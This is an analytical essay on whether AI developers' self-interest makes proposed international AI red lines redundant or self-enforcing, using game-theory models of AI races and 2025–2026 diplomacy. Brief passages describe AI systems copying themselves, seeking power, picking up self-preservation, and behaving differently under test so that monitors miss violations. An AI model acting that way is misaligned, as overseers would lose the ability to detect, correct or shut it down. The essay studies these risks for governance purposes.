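# Whether developers' own interest in avoiding catastrophe makes AI red lines redundant or self-enforcing

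## The claim, and what redundant and self-enforcing mean

AI red lines are proposed international prohibitions on particular uses of artificial intelligence and particular behaviours of AI systems. Typical examples are bans on systems copying themselves onto other computers without permission and on systems helping someone make a biological weapon. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, defines red lines as bans on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Under this definition, a red line applies regardless of the benefit, whereas most rules for technology weigh danger against benefit.

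Supporters often defend red lines by arguing that everyone, including rivals, wants to avoid the catastrophes the lines are meant to prevent. If this is true of developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, then red lines may be self-enforcing, meaning that developers will keep to them without much policing. But the lines may also be redundant, since a ban on what nobody wants to do changes nothing.

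### What the proposals would prohibit

An influential early list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the participants issued in Beijing that March, sets out five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes building a new system of similar ability. No system should unduly increase its own power and influence. None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and none should be able to carry out, by itself, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the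 other four lines.

The scientists thought these lines would have to be enforced. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size, and they wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on an international audit of its rules. They also put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

More than 200 prominent people had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, and more than 300 had signed by July 2026, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the drafting to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples of uses and behaviours to prohibit. The uses are handing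 nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. The behaviours are help with weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. They also list a "termination principle", which rules out any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it.

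Whether a red line covers a use or a behaviour affects how someone comes to cross it. A government that gives launch authority to a machine has chosen to do so, but a developer whose model copies itself to an outside server may not have chosen that. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others contributed, concludes that penalties after the event are the normal way to govern uses, while behaviours may call for design requirements beforehand.

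### No agreement by late November 2026

About a month before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not agreed on any such set of prohibitions, though they had agreed on several related measures. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is not binding and sets no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. The United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week but did not reach a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Their governments did announce a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI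 and Stability?* (2026).

On 9 November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, joined six states in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text contains no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. Later that month, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The US treasury secretary announced it on television, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for more than a decade, ended on 21 November with two more years of discussion and no commitment to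 binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The Global Call's organisers had hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would help define the lines. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, and its next session is in May 2027, well past the deadline, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

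The lack of an agreement is not by itself evidence against the shared-interest claim. Governments decline to sign rules when they think the rules are unnecessary, but also when they fear being bound by them.

### Nobody wants the catastrophe

The Global Call's organisers make the claim about states. They write that even governments divided by rivalry "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders". Red lines are therefore feasible, they argue, as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who signed the call, goes further and calls cooperation against such threats "the only rational way to pursue national interests". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which runs the campaign with The Future Society, another non-profit. He makes a more modest claim, reported in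 the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025), that states that cannot agree on what they want to do with AI should at least agree on what it must never do. Russell and his co-authors come close to making the shared interest part of the definition, since "obvious unacceptability" is one of their three tests of a good red line.

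The argument about states extends easily to developers. The people who run these companies would face the same pandemic as everyone else, and they would earn nothing from a model that had escaped their control. A red line would then prohibit only what each developer already wants to avoid.

None of these supporters concludes that the lines need no enforcement. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, warns of a "race to the bottom", in which competition rewards speed over safety, and in the same paragraph cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on the great powers' "vested interest" in keeping AI under human control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, evidently does not think self-interest is enough either. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council for agreements that ban the use of AI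 to develop biological weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported.

US policy comes closest to the conclusion that no rule is needed. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the same Security Council meeting, and later that month Trump and a group of technology executives signed an accord. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as resting mainly on self-regulation. Trump gives a different reason, that regulation would destroy the technology's potential. Still, self-regulation can prevent catastrophes only if the developers' own interest is enough to prevent them.

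### The critics' dilemma

Critics of red lines can accept that developers share an interest in avoiding catastrophe and use it to argue against the lines. If a developer would not gain by crossing a line, it will stay on the permitted side anyway, and the line has no effect. If it would gain, its interest no longer supports the line, and a prohibition with no other support has no force. Some critics add that lines without force do harm, because each time someone crosses one without consequence, the next becomes less credible.

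The supporters' own criteria lend the dilemma some weight. The Global Call uses "lowest common denominator" to recommend red lines, but AP used the same phrase to explain why the Geneva talks yield so little. The participants decide by consensus, so any country can block a proposal, and the talks produce only what the least willing will accept. Russell and his co-authors write that a red line meant to improve safety engineering must be non-trivial to comply with and must demand far more than a filter on the model's output. But compliance then takes money and time, so somebody will be tempted to avoid it.

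The argument has a gap. People can all want to avoid a catastrophe and yet want to do things that risk one, and they can disagree about how much to give up to prevent it. A developer may sincerely dread engineered pandemics and still resent the six months of testing that would make its model less likely to help cause one.

### Two conclusions from one premise

The dilemma also conflates two ideas that game theory distinguishes. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is how good a result is for one party, counting everything that party cares about, which may include money, survival and other people. A party's *best reply* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A choice is *dominant* if it is a best reply to anything the others might do. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each is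 a best reply to the rest, so no party gains by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to cross a red line by letting their models improve themselves without human approval. Crossing is faster than holding back, which requires a person to approve every step. If each developer thinks crossing is so dangerous for itself that it would hold back even if the other crossed, then holding back is the dominant strategy for both. The red line is then *redundant*, meaning that both developers would act the same way with or without a treaty.

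In a variant of this case, each developer still most wants both to hold, but would rather cross than let the other pull ahead. Both holding is an equilibrium, but so is both crossing, because a developer that expects its rival to cross does best to cross too. The developers may therefore end up in a race that neither wanted, even though both prefer the same outcome. An agreement can get them out of the race by changing what each expects of the other. Such an agreement is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, even without an outside penalty. It is redundant only if each developer was already confident that the other would hold.

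Game theorists call this situation an assurance game. It is a counterexample to the first half of the critics' dilemma, because the developers' interests align and an agreement still has an effect. The second half is stronger. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by crossing the red line whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold. A promise to hold therefore does little, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, will help.

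Even under a self-enforcing agreement, a developer has reason to comply only as long as the others do. A developer that cannot find out what the others are doing cannot tell whether that condition holds, so the agreement may need inspectors even if it needs no outside enforcer.

### Four ways a shared wish can fail

**Doubt about rivals** is the failure that the assurance game describes, and the plainest example comes from states. In February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed non-binding principles on military AI. Officials there described a fear that limiting themselves would leave them behind less constrained rivals, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, a second-hand account drawing on Reuters. Signing an agreement does not by itself remove this doubt. The Soviet Union secretly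 expanded its weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification measures and which the Global Call's organisers cite as a precedent.

**Disagreement about the risk** can defeat restraint even among parties that trust each other. Two developers may agree on how bad a catastrophe would be while one puts its chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand. The first has a reason to hold back, while the second sees holding back as a delay. Governments differ in a similar way. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview, starts from the premise that governments agree that AI carries risks but diverge sharply over what those risks are. The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Verification would not give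 a developer that sees no danger a reason to hold back, but evidence or a penalty might.

**Losses that fall on others** can make crossing a red line profitable even for a developer that understands the danger. In an invented example, a model would earn its developer $50 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the developer, which is worth $1 trillion, and cost the world $20 trillion in all. The developer's expected private loss, the part it bears itself, is $10 billion, so it gains by going ahead. The expected social loss, which includes everyone's losses, is $200 billion, four times what the developer earns. Liability law could narrow the difference, but ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported that the policymakers behind the Paris Call were still promising in November 2026 to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm.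 The problem is probably weaker for the very worst outcomes, which would also kill the developer's staff and owners, but it applies fully to disasters that the company's leaders expect to survive.

**Lack of control over one's own systems** could lead a developer to cross a red line by accident, even if staying within it were every developer's dominant strategy. *AI governance through global red lines* concludes that developers probably cannot prove that their current language models will stay within a red line. Nobody can trace well enough why such a model produces what it does, and a model that learns by imitating people may pick up behaviour, such as self-preservation, that leads it across the line. Users who look for ways around the safeguards add to the risk. Experts at a London meeting in December 2025, whose discussions appear in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable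 AI Risks*, raised a further problem. A system may act one way under test and pursue other goals outside it, so that monitors miss the violation. A rule that requires proof of safety before release might therefore change what developers do, though it cannot supply a method of proof that does not yet exist.

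## Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In an assurance game, developers who trusted each other to respect a red line would respect it themselves, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would still cross it. An agreement that works by reassuring developers about their rivals can therefore succeed only in an assurance game. A verbal description of a danger rarely shows which game developers are in. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several parties to six standard games. The model, instructed to include every plausible match, matched each risk to three games on average. The game depends on how much each developer stands to lose in a catastrophe compared with what it gains by getting ahead.

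### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two developers each choose whether to hold to a red line or deliberately cross it. Leaving catastrophe aside, each earns 6 if both hold. A developer that crosses alone earns 10, because it reaches the market first, and the other earns 2. If both cross, neither gets ahead and each earns 5. In a catastrophe, each developer would suffer a private loss of L. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both hold, 10% if one crosses, and 12% if both do.

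If the rival holds, a developer gets 6 by holding and an expected 10 − 0.10L by crossing, so crossing is better only when L is below 40. If the rival crosses, the developer can expect 2 − 0.10L by holding and 5 − 0.12L by crossing. Crossing then gains 3 and adds only 0.02L in expected losses, so it is better as long as L is below 150.

Below 40, therefore, each developer crosses whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 40 and 150 each does best to copy the other, which makes it an assurance game. Above 150 holding is dominant. The expected payoffs to one developer at four values of L show the change:

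| L | Both hold | It crosses alone | It holds alone | Both cross | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 6 | 5 | −3 | −1 | Assurance game |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | −8 | −7 | Assurance game |
| 200 | 6 | −10 | −18 | −19 | Holding is dominant |

The gap between 40 and 150 is wide because a rival's crossing reduces the risk that a developer can prevent by holding. While the rival holds, a developer that crosses raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10%. Once the rival has crossed, the chance is already 10%, and a second crossing adds only two percentage points. The preventable risk has fallen by four-fifths, while the commercial reward for crossing has fallen only from 4 to 3. So a developer can sincerely believe that a catastrophe would ruin it and still cross after its rival does, because its own restraint would no longer reduce the risk much.

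This depends on the two risks overlapping. If each crossing carried an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the second would add nine percentage points, for a total of 19%. Once L passed 40, each developer would then stay behind the red line regardless of what its rival did, and there would be no assurance game. Overlap is plausible if a terrorist needs only one poorly safeguarded model, but less so if each escaped system does its own damage.

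Within the assurance range, a developer's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold. At L = 50, holding leaves the developer 1 better off than crossing if the rival holds and 2 worse off if the rival crosses, so it should hold only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will. At L = 100, the gain is 6 and the loss is 1, so it needs to be only one-seventh sure. Just above L = 40, it would have to be almost certain.

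A developer that crosses alone gains 4, but its rival loses 4. The two together therefore never gain from crossing, however small L is, yet both cross when L is below 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result for a race in which players choose when to deploy. Even players who fully account for their own ruin deploy too early, because they ignore the ruin of the other player.

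### What an unenforced red line can do

At L = 20, signing a red line changes nothing, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own, getting 8 instead of 6. With a penalty of more than 2, a developer would do best to hold if its rival holds. With a penalty of more than 2.6, it would do best to hold whatever its rival does. At L = 200, the red line is redundant, at least for deliberate crossings.

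Between the thresholds, a red line can change behaviour without any penalty. At L = 50, two developers will both cross if each thinks the other has a 50% chance of holding. If an agreement raises that estimate to 70%, both will hold. A rumour that then lowers it to 60% is enough to undo the agreement, but at L = 100 the same rumour would make no difference.

Game theorists dispute whether a promise can raise confidence at all. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in some assurance games it cannot. In his game, two players get 9 each if both take a risky option and 7 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets nothing and the safe player gets 8. Each player wants the other to take the risk, whatever it plans to do itself, so it will promise to take the risk either way. A listener who understands this learns nothing from the promise.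 Aumann concluded that an agreement to take the risk is not self-enforcing, even though neither player would want to break it alone. He used the term more strictly than the definition given earlier.

His objection applies to the developers in the example. At L = 50, a developer that secretly plans to cross the red line can expect 5 if its rival holds and −1 if its rival crosses. Like an honest developer, it therefore wants its rival to believe in the red line, and it will sign just as readily.

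Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the view that talk generally leads people to the best outcome and the view that nobody should ever believe it. They acknowledged that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would work in his game. They call a promise self-committing if a speaker who is believed then wants to keep it. A promise to hold is self-committing in an assurance game, because a developer that is believed can expect its rival to hold and then does best to hold too. It is not self-committing in a prisoner's dilemma, because being believed makes crossing more profitable.

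In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the dispute on students, and the results mostly favoured Farrell and Rabin. The paper also recounts Farrell's earlier suggestion that the order of events matters. Someone who has already chosen a move before picking a message will say whatever helps, so Aumann is right about that person. Someone who speaks before choosing may still be influenced by having been believed. Developers have often chosen before they speak, because a company that signs a red line may already have the relevant training run under way. It could make its promise more informative by adding something that a company planning to cross the line would refuse, such as access for inspectors.

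### Enmity, crowding and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, gives a reason to be careful about what inspectors reveal. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The winning AI works with probability equal to its team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

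A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how bad losing is as a fraction of how bad a disaster is. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.1, it considers a disaster ten times as bad as losing, which corresponds to a large L in the worked example.

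The incentive to reduce precautions is easiest to see when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Each of n equally cautious teams then wins with probability 1/n. If one team slightly reduces its precautions, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, and each additional win is worth s times e to it. But disaster becomes more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when the precaution level s equals μ/(en), or at full precaution if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Precautions therefore fall as enmity e rises and as more teams join. More teams have this effect because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it loses little by making its own victory more dangerous.

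Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. With μ at 1, so that dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in ability, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
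| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is always safest when teams know no one's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that can see a close runner-up drops most of its precautions to stay in front. The other two columns have no fixed order, since open knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and ability counts for little. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when ability counts for a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

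In an assurance game, developers need to know that their rivals are complying with a red line, but in this model, knowing how far those rivals have progressed does harm. If an inspector certifies that a laboratory is complying but also reveals that it is a month behind, the leader may cross the line out of fear. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

### Four worlds for two superpowers

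In Armstrong's model, teams can always reduce their precautions a little more, and unless ability counts for enough, they end up at a single unsafe equilibrium. An agreement would have to move them away from it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces this sliding scale of precautions with a choice between two policies, and in part of its model an agreement can then hold by itself. The players are two states deciding whether to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at virtually all economically relevant thinking, or to pause and put safety first.

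Four variables describe the contest. The capability gap is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, C, is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. Both states suffer this harm, whichever one built the system. Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A higher σ makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

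In this model, a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. Roussel and colleagues justify the 15% with surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. The 15% is better read as an illustration, because these surveys do not measure how much more dangerous racing is than pausing. The assumption that winning after a pause carries no risk is also optimistic.

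The variables determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. In Trust, which is the assurance game, both racing and both pausing are stable. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Subversion occurs only when there is a capability gap. The leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake a careful rival.

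For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust from there up to about 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. The Trust range is wide for the same reason as in the worked example. The probability of catastrophe is about 12% if one state races alone and 15% if both race, so the second racer adds less than three percentage points.

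The thresholds between worlds depend on C and W only through the ratio of 1 + C to W, which is how bad losing control is relative to losing the race, when both are measured against a safe win. In the case just described, losing control must be about 2.6 times as bad as losing the race for Trust to begin, and about 10 times as bad for Safe Harmony. Fearing catastrophe more therefore has the same effect as fearing defeat less.

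Greater uncertainty (a higher σ) also favours pausing. When σ is 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. When σ is 0.2, racing alone raises it only to 68%, and Safe Harmony begins at a C of about 2.2. If σ is 0.1 but the capability gap is so large that the leader would win 88% of the time on equal effort, there is no Trust world. Both states race when C is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. Subversion lies between those values. There, a red line is redundant for the leader, who would pause anyway, and does not stop the laggard from racing.

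The change from a sliding scale to two options matters more for red lines than the paper suggests. If a state could cut its safety by one percentage point instead of fifteen, then under the formula, mutual pausing between the same evenly matched states would be stable only if losing control were about 4.8 times as bad as losing the race, up from 2.6. Small cuts are more tempting because most of the advantage in a close race comes from the first few cuts. A clear prohibition that left no room for small cuts could therefore be stable where a general promise to be careful would not. Real red lines are probably not that clear, since a developer can often reduce the testing behind a line without openly crossing it.

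Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are moving towards the cooperative worlds because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and the creation of AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. This shows growing alarm, but C is measured against the value of winning, and none of this evidence shows that alarm has grown faster than governments' estimate of that value. The United States and China refused to endorse even the non-binding call of September 2026, which suggests that alarm may not have grown faster.

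Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 letter and in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Anyone can check the algebra, and the thresholds follow from it, so the affiliation is a reason for caution mainly about the choice of 15% and the interpretation of political trends.

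### Where the two readings part

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the argument for racing usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma. They reply that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the danger, and ignore that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue against racing from its advocates' own assumptions.

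Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower nuclear-armed rivals would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Such an advantage requires a very fast jump in ability, which leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Rivals who learned of the project would have reason to attack it before it was finished. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home. A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

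In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore say that verification could be far from perfect and an agreement would need little enforcement.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, allows for both games despite its title. In its model, two countries each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace people in most thinking work, at either a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance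 falls to x, below one-half. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

Accelerating therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in its chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this reward exceeds c and an assurance game if c is larger. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the reward is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and an assurance game when c is 6. In the assurance game, each country holds if its confidence that the other will hold is at least the reward divided by c, which is one-third here.

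In this model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A rival's acceleration therefore removes all of the risk-based reason to hold, compared with four-fifths of it in the worked example. Holding can never be the dominant strategy, however terrible the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues list the alternative, in which a second racer adds to the danger, as a possible extension. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate, which could create conditions for cooperation.

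In both papers, the test is whether the danger of racing outweighs the prize. They differ on whether the danger grows with the prize. Katzke and Futerman assume that it does, because the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes losing control of it fatal. In Abraham and colleagues' model, c is independent of A and B, so a very large prize can come with a modest danger. They name this independence as a limitation.

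The link between prize and danger is plausible, but it does not settle the question, because a larger prize raises both sides of the comparison. The answer also depends on how likely a loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. In one of their examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that puts survival first would then build it. An agreement would change its mind only by making it more than 90% sure that China would not.

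Holding also means different things in the two papers. In the RAND model, some country always develops AGI, so a country that holds still has an even chance of coming second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, if both states hold, nobody builds superintelligence and neither has to fear being defeated by it. Red lines can resemble either case. A ban on building a certain system removes both the prize and the danger, while a rule that a human must approve each step of self-improvement slows the race without removing the prize.

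Most of this work concerns states and applies only partly to developers. A company that comes second loses customers or at worst goes bankrupt, but it isn't conquered, as a state might be. Defeat is therefore less frightening, which should make developers more willing to hold to a red line, though bankruptcy also limits what the owners can lose in any disaster they survive.

Verification may be harder for red lines than for the treaty Katzke and Futerman consider. Citing arms control research, they explain that inspections work best when a forbidden project looks different from permitted ones and is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Otherwise inspectors see either too little to be sure of compliance or more than the inspected state is comfortable revealing. A superintelligence project would be a good candidate for inspection because it would need enormous data centres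 visible from outside, unless developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. Katzke and Futerman expect that arms control for AI in general would not meet these conditions. Red lines against help with biological weapons or against self-replication apply to general-purpose models that millions of people use for other things, and the evidence that a developer had crossed one would usually be in its own systems.

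## When firms can respond to each other

In the games described so far, each side chooses once, so a developer that crosses a red line alone gets the full benefit of its head start before its rival can react. Real developers compete for years, watch each other and can change course. If a rival responds quickly to a crossing, the head start is small, so a developer that would break its promise in a one-off game may keep it.

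In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when the ability to respond to each other is enough to make profit-maximising firms slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. They wrote the working paper in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace itself.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

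There is no risk of disaster as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the probability per year) rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead. Pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because a model already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety work catches up with it.

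A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Profits grow by α − β a year if both race, and by g(α − β) if both move in step with the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, a firm develops at full speed regardless of what has happened. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead advances to the point that is best for it and then waits. Tied firms race below the threshold, advance at speed g when they are on it, and pause above it, unless they are so far above it that waiting would be worse for them than continuing to race.

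The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth exactly as much to the firms as the actual, changing one does. Call it λ, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Per unit of current profit, joint pacing is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each firm and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

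λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. Suppose the hazard is constant, α − β is 0.10 and g is 0.5. Profits then grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing, so pacing pays if the hazard is at least 5% a year. At that hazard, a race has about a 39% chance of ruining both firms within ten years.

So far this compares only what the firms earn when they move together. It isn't an equilibrium condition, because either firm might do better by moving alone.

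### Only racing, both, or only pacing

A firm that breaks away from a tie and races can be sure of earning at least what joint racing would give it, because its rival can at most keep up, and a slower rival takes fewer of its customers. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, nothing can stop either firm from breaking away. If joint pacing is worth more and the rival responds at once, breaking away only starts a joint race that both firms like less, so preferring joint pacing is enough to sustain it, unlike in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The lower equilibrium cutoff is therefore the same (1 − g)(α − β).

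There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, derived from a firm's best response to a rival that always races. A firm level with such a rival gains nothing by slowing down, since the rival advances the frontier anyway. A firm slightly ahead can gain a short safe interval by moving in step with the threshold until the rival draws level, but it forgoes growth of (1 − g)α. Above the upper cutoff, the safe interval is worth more than the forgone growth, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

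With invented values of 0.30 for α and 0.20 for β, the cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, firms only race, and a red line that required pacing would make both give up what they prefer. Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a red line could be self-enforcing without being redundant. Above 15%, the pacing strategy is the only equilibrium, and the red line comes closest to being redundant.

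The pacing strategy keeps firms safe if they start near the threshold, but it may not bring them back if they are already above it. With a hazard of 20% and a discount rate of 15%, two firms that were level with each other but above the threshold would pause only if safety work could catch up within about five years; otherwise they would keep racing.

In the middle region, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and after any departure they race forever, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium, so a firm doesn't act against its own interest by carrying it out. But this kind of cooperation isn't necessarily safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when r + λ is below α, as in the example at a hazard of 10%, firms can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by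 pacing.

Faster safety progress favours pacing but does not always remove the racing equilibrium. If risk rises smoothly from zero above the threshold, a threshold that moves faster also makes racing less dangerous, because the gap between the firms and the threshold grows more slowly. The effective hazard and both cutoffs then shrink towards zero together, and for some risk levels racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. If passing the threshold instead brings a constant hazard of 10% immediately, and α is 0.30, racing everywhere stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds two-thirds.

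These results depend on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. They point out that firms that also cared about any of society's losses would pace more readily, so the model would underestimate their restraint. But under this assumption, a disaster that killed many people and left both firms in business would not count toward the effective hazard. In the example, a 4% yearly chance of a disaster that ends the firms leads to a race, whatever else that disaster would destroy.

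The cutoffs also rise with the profits at stake. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, the lower cutoff at g = 0.5 would be about 35% a year. The value of a disaster-free race would then be finite only with a discount rate above 69%, which suggests that the model fits steady growth better than a boom.

### Capability that rivals cannot see

A developer's best model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what is deployed. A firm that secretly starts to race builds a lead during the lag and keeps it even after its rival finds out and races too. With a one-year lag and g at 0.5, the lead equals half a year of full-speed work.

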